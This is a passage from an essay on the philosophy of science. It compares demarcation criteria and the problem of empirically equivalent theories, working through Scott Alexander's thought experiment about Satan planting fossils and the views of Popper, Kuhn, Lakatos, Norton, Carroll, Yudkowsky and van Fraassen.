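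Pigliucci proposes mapping fields by how much evidence supports them and how sound their theory is. Evolutionary biology is high on both. Many social sciences have plenty of data but less theory, and string theory has sophisticated mathematics but no new evidence. Astrology and intelligent design are low on both. This approach doesn't require an exact boundary around science, and a field can move across the map as evidence comes in.

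Pigliucci would like to make this precise with fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. That would first require measuring soundness and support, and he admits that any such measure would be controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more basic worry from the philosopher Samuel Schindler, who doubts that similarities can justify grouping things together unless we already know which similarities are relevant. Astrology resembles astronomy in using planetary tables, for example, and we need a reason to think this resemblance matters less than others.

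Each new bone fits paleontology and the story that Satan planted the fossils equally well, so the evidence axis can't separate them, which leaves soundness. Pigliucci rejects astrology partly because it conflicts with physics, astronomy and biology, so anyone who accepted it would have to give up most of established science. The fossil story would also score badly on soundness, because it conflicts with much of what biologists and geologists believe about the past. But its supporters could say that Satan also arranged the evidence for those beliefs, and then this test too would depend on whether we already trust the established sciences.

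### Solving puzzles and predicting new facts

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued in an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970) that Popper had mistaken the rare dramatic moments in science for the whole of it. Tests of an entire theory, like the 1919 eclipse expedition, hardly ever happen. In what Kuhn called normal science, researchers take the current theory for granted and use it to solve puzzles. A researcher might guess, for example, that something in her rats' diet is making them fat. If she is wrong, her colleagues blame her and not the theory. Kuhn thought that this everyday work, which Popper had mostly ignored, best distinguished science from other activities.

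Kuhn compared astronomy with astrology. Astrologers made many predictions that plainly failed, as even the keenest of them admitted. They explained that few people knew the exact moment of their birth, and that the tables of planetary positions were unreliable. Kuhn saw nothing unscientific in these excuses, since doctors and weather forecasters make similar ones. But he argued that an astronomer whose prediction failed could take new measurements, or adjust the circles on which the planets were supposed to move. An astrologer had rules to apply, but a failed forecast had too many possible causes for him to learn anything from it or treat it as a puzzle to solve.

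Popper answered that astrologers did solve puzzles, so Kuhn would have to count astrology as a science. He also called it a disaster to replace a rational criterion with a sociological one.

Suppose paleontologists find a plesiosaur in rock they thought had formed on dry land. Their puzzle is to explain how it got there. Perhaps their map of the ancient sea is wrong, or a river carried the carcass inland, and they can look for fossil shells or river gravel to find out. Someone who believes that Satan buries fossils to deceive us can say only that Satan put it there. To predict where Satan will bury the next one, he has to solve the paleontologists' puzzle first. By Kuhn's standard, he is doing paleontology if he works on that puzzle and isn't doing science if he doesn't. The standard describes well what is odd about his position, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. Kuhn himself said that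 astrology had no puzzles and so would not have been a science even if the stars did rule people's lives.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, wanted a more informative standard for the quality of a theory. In a radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) proposed judging whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, that its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they are willing to change. Scientists who dropped a theory whenever facts contradicted it would have none left, because every programme always has anomalies. Newton's theory could not properly explain the Moon's motion when he published it, and a physicist refuted Einstein's relativity in the year it appeared.

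For Lakatos, a programme is progressive if it predicts surprising new facts and some of the predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, and the prediction came true after both men had died. A programme is degenerating if its supporters only invent theories to fit facts they already know. Lakatos's example, like one of Popper's, was Marxism. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with each other. When these predictions failed, Marxists explained the Russian revolution and the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China only after the event.

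The usual objection is that Lakatos doesn't tell scientists when to give up on a research programme. He said that new programmes may need decades to succeed, and that it isn't dishonest to try to rescue a degenerating one as long as its record is public. Newtonian astronomers had predicted Neptune, but then failed for more than fifty years to explain Mercury's orbit. An astronomer in 1900 could not have used Lakatos's criteria to decide whether to keep looking for Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain it. A historian could apply them after general relativity explained the orbit in 1915, but by then astronomers no longer had to make that decision.

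People who believe that Satan planted the fossils resemble Lakatos's Marxists, because whenever paleontologists predict a new kind of fossil and find it, they say Satan planted that one too. But they could also make the prediction in advance, by asking the paleontologists what they expect to find and announcing that Satan buried it. The two theories imply the same new facts, so the only difference is who thought of them first. We can learn a lot from this difference about who is doing the research, but it is less clear what we can learn from it about the Mesozoic.

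The philosopher Daniel Rothbart comes closest to excluding the Satan story directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asks whether a theory is worth testing. To qualify, it must account for what its rival explains and have testable implications that conflict with the rival's. The Satan story fails the second requirement because its predictions never conflict with those of paleontology. For the same reason, paleontology fails when the Satan story is its rival. Rothbart's rule gives the right answer only if we treat paleontology as the established theory and the Satan story as the newcomer.

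### Signs of bad conduct, and deferring to experts

Sven Ove Hansson explains in the encyclopedia that we need the word "pseudoscience" as well as "wrong" because ordinary scientific argument has little effect on some people who are wrong. A paleontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's will probably listen to her colleagues and change her mind, but a typical creationist who thinks that people lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus rex* will avoid the arguments against that belief.

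Many philosophers have therefore drawn up lists of warning signs. Hansson's 1983 list has seven, including experiments that nobody else can repeat, handpicked examples, and tests that supporters have designed only to confirm the theory. Such lists can identify many different faults, but they tend to get longer. Martin Mahner named twenty criteria and thought there might be as many as fifty. Angelo Fasce collected seventy from 21 published lists. Ilmari Hirvonen and Janne Karisto suggested giving each criterion a weight and setting a threshold for the total, but nobody has a principled way to choose the weights.

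Pigliucci's co-editor Maarten Boudry would shorten the lists by including only the ways to make an unreliable theory look reliable, as signs that someone is faking. These are fewer than the countless ways a theory can be unreliable, and they are much the same in every field.

How the story of the planted fossils fares against such a list depends on who tells it. A preacher who presents it as the best account of the fossil record, and counts every new bone as confirmation, shows several of the signs, while Scott Alexander, who tells it as a thought experiment, shows none. These lists are useful for deciding whom to trust, but they can't help with a story that nobody presents as reliable.

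Hansson also judges the theory itself. A claim is not scientific if it conflicts with the most reliable knowledge now available about its subject. This standard applies to history as well as physics, so it covers Holocaust denial. The verdict can change over time. Newton's theory of gravity was excellent science in the nineteenth century, but Hansson says that anyone who claimed today that it was more than a very good approximation would be promoting pseudoscience.

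The standard leaves the decision to specialists, so the rest of us have to know who the specialists are. In Plato's *Charmides*, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Socrates concludes that only someone who knows medicine can tell a real doctor from a quack. But a person who wants to learn medicine has to choose a teacher first, and quacks also claim to be experts.

Among these standards, Hansson's most clearly rules out the story of the planted fossils, because paleontologists know that dinosaurs lived and, according to the story, they didn't. A defender of the story would reply that paleontologists reliably know only where the bones are, and that the story is consistent with this. We can say we know that dinosaurs lived only if we have already ruled out a deceiver who planted the fossils, and Hansson's standard gives no grounds for doing that.

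### How strongly the evidence supports a theory

In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, John Norton (2025) argues that it is a mistake to look for a quick test of whether something is science. He thinks science is good when the evidence for it is strong, and that this strength comes in degrees. The conservation of energy has enormous evidential support. Atomic theories had almost none for most of their history, and they were also unfalsifiable because their supporters said atoms were far too small to detect. Norton still thinks it would have been clumsy to class them with the invisible spirits of nineteenth-century seances.

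His main complaint is that falsifiability is too easy to satisfy. In the nineteenth century, Samuel Rowbotham and Alex Gleason argued that the Earth is a flat disc with the North Pole at its centre and a wall of ice around the rim. On such a disc, circles of latitude keep getting longer south of the equator, while on a globe they get shorter. If the map shows distances from the North Pole correctly, a voyage around the world at 45 degrees south would be more than three times as long as on a globe, which sailors could easily notice. Rowbotham and Gleason accepted this test and collected sailors' reports of trouble navigating in the far south.

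The flat-Earth theory was therefore falsifiable and false, as was Newton's. Norton says the difference is that Newton's theory agreed with the evidence available when he proposed it, while the flat-Earth theory contradicted centuries of measurements from the start.

Dowsers claim they can find underground water by walking over it with a stick. By the early twentieth century, physicists knew enough about electricity, magnetism and gravity to rule out any physical way for this to work. In 1911 the physicist William Barrett instead suggested that dowsers were clairvoyant. In 1917 the US Geological Survey, tired of inquiries, warned the public that dowsing was discredited. Dowsing remained easy to test, and in 1986 the German research ministry funded a trial with 500 dowsers, the *Scheunen* or "barn" experiment. People argued fiercely about whether the results favoured dowsing. Norton holds that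 dowsing has repeatedly failed its tests, and that being testable has not made it any more credible.

The accusation that creationism is untestable backfired. In 1999 the US National Academy of Sciences said that creation science "cannot be meaningfully tested". Defenders of intelligent design replied in 2005 that their claim would be refuted by a realistic series of evolutionary steps leading to the rotating motor that drives a bacterium's flagellum, or tail. In 2008 the Academy described such a series. Norton finds the Academy's answer effective, but points out that the Academy, by refuting the claim, had conceded that the claim was falsifiable.

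Popper has a partial defence. His rules of method forbid rescues like Barrett's appeal to clairvoyance. He could also accept that the flat Earth was a scientific theory, already refuted when Rowbotham proposed it. But this puts Rowbotham's theory in the same category as Newton's, which Norton objects to.

Norton also thinks that falsifiability can exclude good science. Cosmologists assume that the universe is roughly uniform on a large enough scale. Astronomers keep finding irregularities on the largest scales they can survey, but if space is infinite, a cosmologist can always say that the right scale is larger still. Likewise, searching could never refute the existence of an undiscovered chemical element between nitrogen and oxygen, because it might always be somewhere else, but physicists have excellent evidence from atomic physics and quantum theory that no such element is possible.

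Norton is most worried about sciences that study the past. Most of the evidence for evolution comes from fossils, the distribution of species and comparisons of DNA, which biologists collect first and then interpret. Yet in 2008 the Academy defined science by its testable explanations and predictions. Norton thinks this definition is why the Academy gave so much space to one fossil, *Tiktaalik*, which it could present as a successful prediction. He would have preferred the Academy simply to ask creationists for their evidence that supernatural forces had acted.

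Popper could not accept this view, because he denied that evidence ever makes a theory more probable. Norton calls this a principled mistake. The philosopher Wesley Salmon had pointed out that if a theory's survival of tests is only a fact about its past, it gives us no reason to rely on the theory tomorrow, as engineers do every day. Hans Reichenbach, Salmon's teacher, argued that Popper needed induction anyway, since scientists who accept an observation as a refutation take the risk that the observation is wrong.

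Norton concedes that unfalsifiability can be a warning sign. Sometimes it shows that no evidence could bear on a theory, as with parallel universes that never affect ours. He wouldn't call such ideas responsible empirical science, but he wouldn't class them with stories about aliens building the pyramids either. He suggests they may be speculations worth keeping in case they become useful. In other cases, a theory looks unfalsifiable because its supporters explain away every failure, as the dowsers did. In both cases, the underlying fault is in how the theory relates to the evidence.

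He accepts that there is no simple way to measure how strong evidence is, and that experts can disagree about it for years, as geologists did over continental drift. His approach therefore can't give a judge or a journalist a quick answer.

Norton would ask for evidence of the deceiver, and any we find is equally good evidence of dinosaurs. But the story also guarantees that no bone can favor dinosaurs over the deceiver. Paleontologists can add that people have often seen animals die and mud cover their remains, while nobody has seen a demon bury a skeleton. A defender of the story accepts all of this and denies only that it shows what happened in the Mesozoic. The case against the story therefore depends on reasoning from what people have observed to what they haven't, and Popper thought nobody could justify that step.

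## The view that untestable claims can be judged by simplicity and explanation

Scientists take that step whenever they describe something that happened before there were people to see it. Scott Alexander thinks they are right to do so, and that scientists ordinarily have to choose between theories that no test can tell apart. When two theories fit the evidence equally well, he would choose the simpler or more elegant one.

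Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay about the buried fossils begins with some quick ways to dismiss the story. One is to place grand deceptions outside science, with conspiracy theories and radical scepticism. If this applied to all hoaxes, it would exclude work that archaeologists do, since they often have to deal with planted evidence and investigate it as they would anything else. It would exclude the 1953 exposure of Piltdown Man, which was announced in 1912 as an early human ancestor from Sussex but was really a human skull with an orangutan's jaw.

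Others would dismiss the story because Satan is supernatural. Alexander thinks that if demons did interfere with the world, we could study them by the usual methods.

People also say that the story is unfalsifiable, since no test distinguishes it from paleontology. Alexander replies that the lack of such a test counts equally against paleontology, so it makes both of them pseudoscience or neither. A naive follower of Popper (Alexander doubts there are any) would have to say that science can predict where the bones are, but that what put them there is a mystical question.

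The Piltdown comparison only partly helps Alexander. It shows that scientists may consider a hoax, but in that case investigators found scratches where the forger had filed down the teeth. Satan's hoax in Alexander's example leaves no trace, so scientists still need some way to judge it.

Alexander compares theories by asking which requires fewer other strange things to be true, involves fewer hidden variables and changes less of what we already believe. He admits he has no rigorous definition of this kind of simplicity, but he thinks the dinosaur explanation is easily the simpler one.

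### The Sphinx and the sphere

Most archaeologists think that the pharaoh Khafre built the Great Sphinx. A respectable minority credit Khufu. A few people say that Atlanteans or aliens built it long before Egypt existed, and they have adjusted their story to fit everything archaeologists have found. Someone may yet dig up a tablet on which Khufu says he built it, but it may also be that no more evidence survives.

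If scientists couldn't judge questions that nobody can test any further, they couldn't say whether the pharaoh Khafre or the Atlanteans built the Sphinx. Alexander thinks Egyptologists may weigh the theories and give, say, an 80% chance to Khafre, almost 20% to Khufu, another pharaoh, and one in a hundred million to Atlantis. Anyone who thinks Egyptologists need a test to judge between the two pharaohs will find it hard to explain why they may reject Atlantis without one.

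Simplicity is only part of the case against Atlantean builders. Before the excavations, someone who believed in them should have thought there was a fair chance of finding strange alloys or an unknown script, so the ordinary Egyptian remains are evidence against them. The believer can reply that these particular Atlanteans left only things that look Egyptian. That version fits the evidence perfectly, but it is much more specific, so its prior probability should be much lower.

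A reply to Alexander, *The Devil Made Me Write This Post Explaining Why He Probably Didn’t*, recommends living with the uncertainty. It describes a detective with three suspects who fit the evidence about equally well. A fire then destroys the crime scene and kills all three. According to the reply, she should always say that any of them could have done it. Alexander can agree, because she has no reason to think one suspect less likely than the others. But if somebody proposed a ghost as a fourth suspect, she wouldn't have to give the ghost a 25% chance.

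Alexander's other example is an invented case from physics. Physicists have measured the masses of a hundred related particles and can't explain them. Then a theorist notices that if the first mass is *x*, the second is 2π*x* and the third is (4/3)π*x*³, the formulas for the circumference and volume of a sphere of radius *x*. The other masses match other properties of the sphere. She proposes that such a sphere exists, curled up in an extra dimension. (Alexander apologises for the physics, and the formula for the third mass could hold only in one system of units.) She already knew all the masses, there are no more particles to discover, and reaching the sphere would take a particle accelerator the size of the Moon. Alexander says we would have to be crazy not to find her theory at least pretty plausible.

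One reader of Slate Star Codex objected that measuring more particles could test the pattern, though Alexander had ruled that out. Another offered a real example, the Koide formula. It adds the masses of the electron and its two heavier relatives, the muon and the tau, and divides the total by the square of the sum of the masses' square roots. The result is 2/3 to within one part in 100,000. A third reader said the formula still holds now that measurements are about 25 times more precise than when it was first published. Sceptics answered that with three numbers to combine, some formula is bound to come close to a simple fraction.

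A hundred masses would be very unlikely to match a sphere by chance, so the data are evidence for the pattern over a hundred unrelated numbers. But no data could support the sphere over the claim that the masses follow the formulas and there is no sphere, so that choice has to rest on simplicity or explanation. Alexander thinks that accepting the formulas and ruling the sphere out of science would be like describing dinosaur bones but refusing to speculate about what produced them. He thinks physicists who believe in many worlds reason as someone who accepts the sphere would.

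### The supernova chemists

In a follow-up, Alexander imagines a country where chemists believe, and every child learns at school, that mixing an acid and a base produces salt and water and also makes a star explode beyond the cosmic horizon. The cosmic horizon is the distance beyond which light leaving a star today will never reach us, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

A visitor asks the chemists why they don't leave the supernova out. They answer that chemistry without it makes exactly the same predictions, so the visitor is quibbling over a trivial distinction. When the visitor objects that the supernova makes no difference to what anyone should expect to observe, the chemists agree, and add that leaving it out makes no difference either.

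They are right about that, but hardly anyone who hears the story would keep the supernova. Part of the reason is a simple fact about probability. If C is ordinary chemistry and S is the claim about the star, then

P(C and S) = P(C) × P(S | C)

Since P(S | C) can't be more than 1, C and S together can't be more probable than C alone. Chemists who drop the supernova claim and say nothing about distant stars therefore never lower their chance of being right, and they raise it unless S was already certain given C.

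This doesn't show that the supernova is unlikely. For that we can borrow an argument from *The Devil Made Me Write This Post*, which suggests asking creationists why Satan buried the bones and not Loki. We can likewise ask the chemists why one star explodes and not two, or why it explodes instead of turning green. They have no more evidence for their version than for these alternatives, and most of the versions contradict each other, so each can have only a small share of the probability.

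The answer could also matter a great deal. If inhabited planets orbit the star, the chemists kill everyone on them whenever they neutralise an acid, so they ought to stop.

*Comparing Empirically Identical Theories* (2023) uses the same probability argument against the Satan story, which it treats as paleontology with something added. But the story contradicts paleontology's claim that dinosaurs lived, so neither theory contains the other. To choose between them, we have to compare two complete accounts of where the bones came from.

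The physicist David Deutsch (2015) would compare them as explanations. In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, he argues that scientists never test the great majority of theories that fit the existing evidence, because they first reject them as bad explanations. An explanation is bad to the extent that it seems not to account for what it is supposed to explain, seems to conflict with other good explanations, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. The Satan story has at least the last of these faults. If paleontologists had found horses buried among the dinosaurs, its supporters could have said that Satan buried horses too.

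Deutsch follows Popper in refusing to assign probabilities to theories, and he warns that a good explanation is sometimes less true than a bad one. His standard of good explanation gives scientists a reason to discard the Satan story, but it doesn't tell them how unlikely the story is, which is what Alexander wants to know.

### Carroll's five levels

Alexander takes part of his argument from the physicist Sean Carroll, who defends the multiverse as ordinary science. Carroll (2018), in *Beyond Falsifiability*, distinguishes five levels of falsifiability:

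1. No test that we can even imagine could conflict with the theory. Carroll gives Popper's view of Freud, Adler and Marx as the example.
2. We can imagine tests but could never carry them out, such as looking beyond the cosmic horizon.
3. The laws of physics allow a test, but it is hopelessly impractical, like building a particle accelerator the size of the galaxy.
4. We can carry out tests, but they will only ever cover some of the values that the theory allows.
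5. We can carry out a test that would settle the matter. General relativity would be false, for example, if large masses did not bend light.

Carroll thinks the important line falls between the first level and the second. A theory on the second level or higher makes a definite claim about the world, so it could be true even if we never find out. He says a theory on the first level has no real chance of being true, because it doesn't distinguish what is true from what isn't.

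Carroll's example of the fourth level is dark energy, which makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. Its density may be changing too slowly for any instrument to measure, just as the photon may have a mass too small to detect. Nobody concludes that changing dark energy is an unscientific idea. Physicists test it where they can and gradually lose interest as the remaining possibilities shrink.

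By this standard, the Satan story could be true. We can imagine looking for dinosaurs in a Mesozoic swamp, although nobody can go back and do it, so the story belongs on the second level. The chemists' supernova belongs there too, because we can imagine watching the star. Carroll's line only excludes theories that contain no claims, so it doesn't exclude these two, which contain many.

Carroll may also judge the lowest level too harshly. Van Fraassen's drifting universe belongs there, because no observer anywhere could detect the drift. But the claim specifies a definite velocity, so it isn't vague in the way Popper thought Freud's theory was. Some philosophers would say it could be true.

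Carroll judges theories above his line by asking which one best explains the data. He takes his standards from Kuhn, who listed accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Accuracy means fitting the data, and the other four help set the priors. Carroll says there is no algorithm for combining them and scientists have to use their judgment. He says that accounting for the data is always by far the most important quality of a theory, and that elegance can't replace it.

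To show that priors matter in ordinary physics, Carroll compares general relativity with a second theory that is the same except that gravity becomes repulsive in the year 2100. He says the two are equally falsifiable and equally supported by the evidence. But every sensible scientist, he says, would consider the second extremely unlikely, because it is more complicated without explaining anything more.

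The two theories have equal support now, but they are not empirically equivalent, because people in 2100 can tell which is right by whether they are still on the ground. So the example doesn't show how to choose between theories that no test can ever distinguish.

Still, the example shows that passing tests isn't enough, even for theories that everyone considers scientific. We could write other versions in which gravity reverses in 2101 or 2102, and all of them have passed every test that general relativity has passed. Anyone who expects gravity to stay attractive in those years is relying on something besides test results. Defenders of testability can answer that we can check our preference for the simpler theory in this case, because each year in which gravity stays attractive refutes one of its rivals, whereas we will never be able to check whether the chemists' star exploded.

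### The spaceship beyond the horizon

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that tested theories can give us reason to believe in things we can't observe. In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), he considers a spaceship that crosses the cosmic horizon, after which nobody on Earth can ever interact with it. Yudkowsky says the ship continues to exist, although we can't test this. He says we know it does because we have seen that objects generally continue to exist.

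Yudkowsky contrasts this with the claim that on 22 March 2003, the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. Nobody can test that claim either, but he considers it meaningful and false.

Yudkowsky explains the difference in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), using a photon sent off into empty space. Observations support general laws, and the simplest laws that fit the observations make no exception for things that are too far away to affect us. If we believe these laws, we should believe what they imply, including that the photon still exists. To say that it vanishes, we would have to add another law. Yudkowsky calls the photon an "implied invisible". An "additional invisible" is something unobservable that the tested laws don't imply, such as the Flying Spaghetti Monster eating the photon, or the photon hitting a speck of dust if we had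 no reason to think that it did. Yudkowsky would leave such claims at their prior probability and form no further belief about them.

By this standard, the chemists' supernova is an additional invisible. The dinosaurs are more like the spaceship, because what scientists know about how fossils form implies that the bones in the rock came from animals. Nothing they know implies that a demon buried them.

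*The Devil Made Me Write This Post* jokes that a billion dinosaurs are 999,999,999 more entities than we need to explain the bones. Yudkowsky would answer that only extra laws make a theory more complicated, so a billion dinosaurs obeying the same laws add no complexity.

Yudkowsky argues in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* that a vanishing photon would violate the conservation of energy. One reader objected that physicists accept this law because it has held wherever they have looked, and that it would be wrong if photons did vanish once they were out of reach. The evidence fits "energy is always conserved" and "energy is conserved wherever we can check" equally well, and only the first implies that the photon survives.

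Yudkowsky can reply that the first law is simpler. His distinction then depends on a preference for simplicity, so it can't justify one. But he applies the preference to laws, not directly to photons or spaceships, and we already have to prefer simpler laws in order to predict anything. Without that preference, we couldn't say whether gravity will still be attractive in 2101.

Another reader said there is no point in arguing with someone who believes nothing exists beyond the horizon but expects all the same experiences as Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a ship sent to found a colony so far away that, by the time it arrives, the colonists can never send a message back. Whether the ship is worth sending depends on whether the colonists will still exist once they get there.

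The colony is also a counterexample to the claim in *The Devil Made Me Write This Post* that people whose theories are truly indistinguishable should make the same decisions. Two people could agree about everything anyone on Earth will ever see and still disagree about whether to launch the ship.

### Whether usefulness matters more

*The Teaching Heuristic for Non-Empirical Science*, a post by the physicist who writes the blog 4 gravitons, agrees with Alexander that science uses non-empirical reasoning. Without it, we could treat the world only as a black box that produces experimental results. But the post argues that we can judge theories by how well they teach us about the world, and that simplicity isn't the main standard. We trust science because it lets us do things such as build technology, design experiments and propose new theories. A good theory helps us do these things, either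 by making correct predictions or by explaining the world in a way that makes it easier to think about.

The supernova chemists would have to teach their students the life cycle of stars, which the students would never use again in the course. Creationists who wanted to make the right predictions would have to teach every era of geologic history and every theory of dinosaur evolution, as well as the devil's psychology. The physicist similarly complains that many-worlds introduces difficult ideas early and leaves students doing the same experiments as before.

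*Comparing Empirically Identical Theories* makes a related point with a story about King Solomon, who puts a temple into orbit using a theory called "God Likes General Relativity". This theory has the same practical consequences as general relativity, but a time traveller tells Solomon that plain general relativity is more likely to be true. Solomon asks whether switching theories would improve his subjects' lives. The traveller admits that it wouldn't, so Solomon sees no reason to switch.

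Defenders of simplicity can reply that Solomon and the physicist are asking which theory to use, while Alexander is asking which one to believe. Physicists teach Newton's mechanics to engineers because it is easier than relativity and good enough for bridges, but they don't believe it is strictly true. *The Teaching Heuristic* leaves the same gap between using a theory and believing it, since the physicist doesn't claim to know that many-worlds is false.

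They can also say that the devil theory is hard to teach because it is complicated. Students need to learn everything paleontologists know about where bones turn up, and then learn about the devil as well. But usefulness and simplicity can conflict when a complicated theory is easy to teach. The chemists could skip the life cycle of stars and tell their students only that a star explodes. That would take about five seconds, but it wouldn't make the supernova any more likely to have happened.

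## The view that we should withhold belief or deny that the theories differ

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen based his account of science, constructive empiricism, on the difference between using a theory and believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* takes its definition of the view from his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*. On this view, science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, which means that everything they imply about observable things and events is true. Scientists who accept a theory believe that it is empirically adequate, but they needn't believe the rest of it. Scientific realists hold instead that science aims at theories that are true throughout, and that to accept a theory is to believe it.

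Van Fraassen still reads theories literally, so "electrons exist" is true if there are electrons and false if there aren't. When two theories contradict each other about something unobservable, at most one of them is true. He denies only that science requires anyone to have an opinion about which, if either, is true.

Accepting a theory also involves committing to use it to design experiments and answer questions. Robert Millikan, for example, measured the charge of the electron by watching droplets of oil. A realist would say that he discovered a fact about electrons. Van Fraassen says that Millikan found a regularity in how observable things behave and supplied a number that atomic theory had left unspecified.

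Scott Alexander and Sean Carroll treat simplicity as a reason to think a theory more probable. Van Fraassen finds it absurd to suppose that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated. In *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001), he compares believing a theory because it is simple or explanatory to believing in angels only because the idea is comforting. Comfort doesn't make angels more likely to exist. He thinks simplicity and explanatory power don't make a theory more likely to be true either, so they are good reasons to work with it but not to believe it.

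The encyclopedia cites an experiment by Tania Lombrozo in which people chose whether to explain a patient's symptoms by one disease or by two together. Most preferred the single disease until she described the pair as ten times as likely. So people can favor simple explanations more than the odds justify, but the experiment doesn't show whether simpler theories in physics are more likely to be true.

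Van Fraassen permits people to withhold belief but doesn't require it. He gives the example of Siméon Poisson, who was convinced that light consisted of particles and designed an experiment to refute Augustin Fresnel's wave theory. The result supported Fresnel. Van Fraassen says that it wasn't irrational for Poisson to believe in the particles, but that he could also have rationally believed neither theory.

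### Where observation stops

Van Fraassen calls something observable if there are circumstances in which we would observe it with our unaided senses if it were present. Jupiter's moons are observable because an astronaut close enough to them could see them without a telescope, but electrons are not, because nobody could see one from any distance.

He says that light isn't observable either. The physicist Arthur Zajonc built a box that light enters without striking anything inside. Anyone who looks in sees only darkness until a lever moves an object into the light, and then the object shines brightly.

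Van Fraassen compares the images in a microscope to rainbows. Everyone can see a rainbow, and a camera can photograph it, but there is no coloured arch in the sky, and people standing in different places see the rainbow in different places. A microscope image may be a picture of a real paramecium, a single-celled organism. But we can't check this by looking at the paramecium itself, as we could check a tree's reflection in a pond by looking at the tree.

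The standard objection is that van Fraassen's line is arbitrary. In *Constructive Empiricism*, a draft chapter, Norton (2023) quotes a series that the philosopher Grover Maxwell described in 1962, which runs from looking through a vacuum to looking through a windowpane, glasses, binoculars, a weak microscope and a strong one. Wherever we say that observation stops, the next step looks much like the last. Van Fraassen replies that almost every distinction has this problem. We can't say exactly when day becomes night, but noon is still different from midnight. He doesn't much mind if someone counts looking through an ordinary microscope as observation, as long as they stop before the electron microscope.

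This answers the complaint that the line is vague, but not that it shouldn't matter. Paul Churchland points out that humans happen to be able to change their location but not their size. He imagines humanoids born with electron microscopes attached to their left eyes, who would say they see viruses. A human at the eyepiece of an electron microscope is in the same position, yet van Fraassen would count the virus as unobservable for the human.

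Van Fraassen answers that "observable" means observable to us. If we accept the humanoids as members of our community, viruses become observable; otherwise, the humanoids are just reliable instruments. In 1985 he defended the importance of our limits by saying that experience is our only legitimate source of information about the world. He later decided that this slogan made no literal sense, so his reply has less support.

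Ian Hacking objects with the example of a machine that makes grids of the same shape in smaller and smaller sizes. The smallest are invisible to the naked eye, but microscopes that work on quite different physical principles all show the expected shape. Hacking thinks it would be unreasonable to call this a coincidence. Van Fraassen replies that the argument assumes the agreement must have a true explanation, and he doesn't accept that every regularity must have one.

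Other critics say that van Fraassen believes too much for an empiricist. Anyone who believes that general relativity is empirically adequate believes that gravity won't become repulsive in 2100, and no observation so far favours that over the alternative. Bradley Monton and van Fraassen reply that if science aimed only to get right what people have already observed, scientists would have no reason to do experiments that produce something new. This is a good reason for science to aim at empirical adequacy, but it is less clear why it should make anyone confident that a theory has achieved it.

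### Dinosaurs and electrons

An observer in the Mesozoic could have seen a dinosaur without instruments, so dinosaurs are observable by van Fraassen's definition. McMullin (2003) points out in *Van Fraassen's Unappreciated Realism* that anyone who calls paleontology empirically adequate therefore has to believe that dinosaurs existed, whereas someone can call atomic physics empirically adequate and have no opinion on whether electrons exist.

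Paleontology and the story of the planted fossils are not empirically equivalent in van Fraassen's sense, because they disagree about which animals lived in the Mesozoic, even if no evidence anyone can now collect will settle the disagreement. Scientists who accept paleontology must believe that the story is false.

McMullin finds it odd to treat dinosaurs and electrons so differently. Paleontologists infer dinosaurs from the traces they left, and physicists infer electrons from their effects in much the same way. Van Fraassen can answer that dinosaurs are animals, and we already know what animals are like, but physicists have been wrong about what kind of thing a particle is. In the early twentieth century they pictured particles as tiny, lasting objects. Later physics implied that the number of particles can be indefinite, and can differ between observers moving differently. Van Fraassen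 thinks this makes particles rather like shadows and rainbows.

The philosopher Derek Turner argues in *Making Prehistory* that dinosaurs are no easier to know about than particles. Nobody can see or bump into a living dinosaur or an X-ray photon. Physicists can at least crash particles together and see what happens, but nobody can experiment on a dinosaur, and fossilisation destroys much of the evidence. Turner gives the colour of dinosaurs as an example of something we will never know. Paleontologists have since worked out the colours of a few feathered ones from traces of pigment, so he was too pessimistic about that, but his general point stands.

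In *The natural historical attitude*, Turner (2007) concludes that constructive empiricism leads to scepticism about all of prehistory, and that this is reason enough to reject it. He opens his chapter on the subject with a quotation from Simon Blackburn, who calls it "fake modesty" when people say they don't really believe in trilobites and merely organise their thinking about fossils as if trilobites had existed.

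The accusation is unfair to van Fraassen if trilobites are observable, because then he would expect anyone who accepts paleontology to believe in them. *Making Prehistory*, a review of Turner's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sides with van Fraassen here, arguing that the laws of nature would have to bend much less for us to see a dinosaur than an electron.

A blog post, *Constructive empiricism and the past* (2017), is less sure. It asks why an imaginary shrinking machine doesn't make bacteria observable if an imaginary trip to the Mesozoic makes dinosaurs observable. The post would count as observable everything that people have ever observed. This includes the Black Death, which many people saw and left reports of, but not dinosaurs, since there were no people in the Mesozoic. The post accepts that constructive empiricism implies scepticism about dinosaurs, and doesn't find this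 especially extreme.

If Turner is right, van Fraassen can't say that science gives anyone a reason to believe the fossil story is false. He can say only that it is not worth using, because paleontology is more convenient. Either way, he doesn't have to call the story unscientific, since he is describing what science aims at and not proposing a test that every scientific claim must pass.

Even if dinosaurs are observable, van Fraassen doesn't tell us why we should accept paleontology. Norton objects that constructive empiricism gives no guide to which theories deserve acceptance, and he traces this to a deep scepticism about learning from experience. Van Fraassen has written that he doesn't think induction exists, and he counts any consistent and coherent beliefs as rational. By that standard, someone who believes that Satan buried the bones is not irrational if the rest of their beliefs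 are consistent with it.

### Theories with the same observable content

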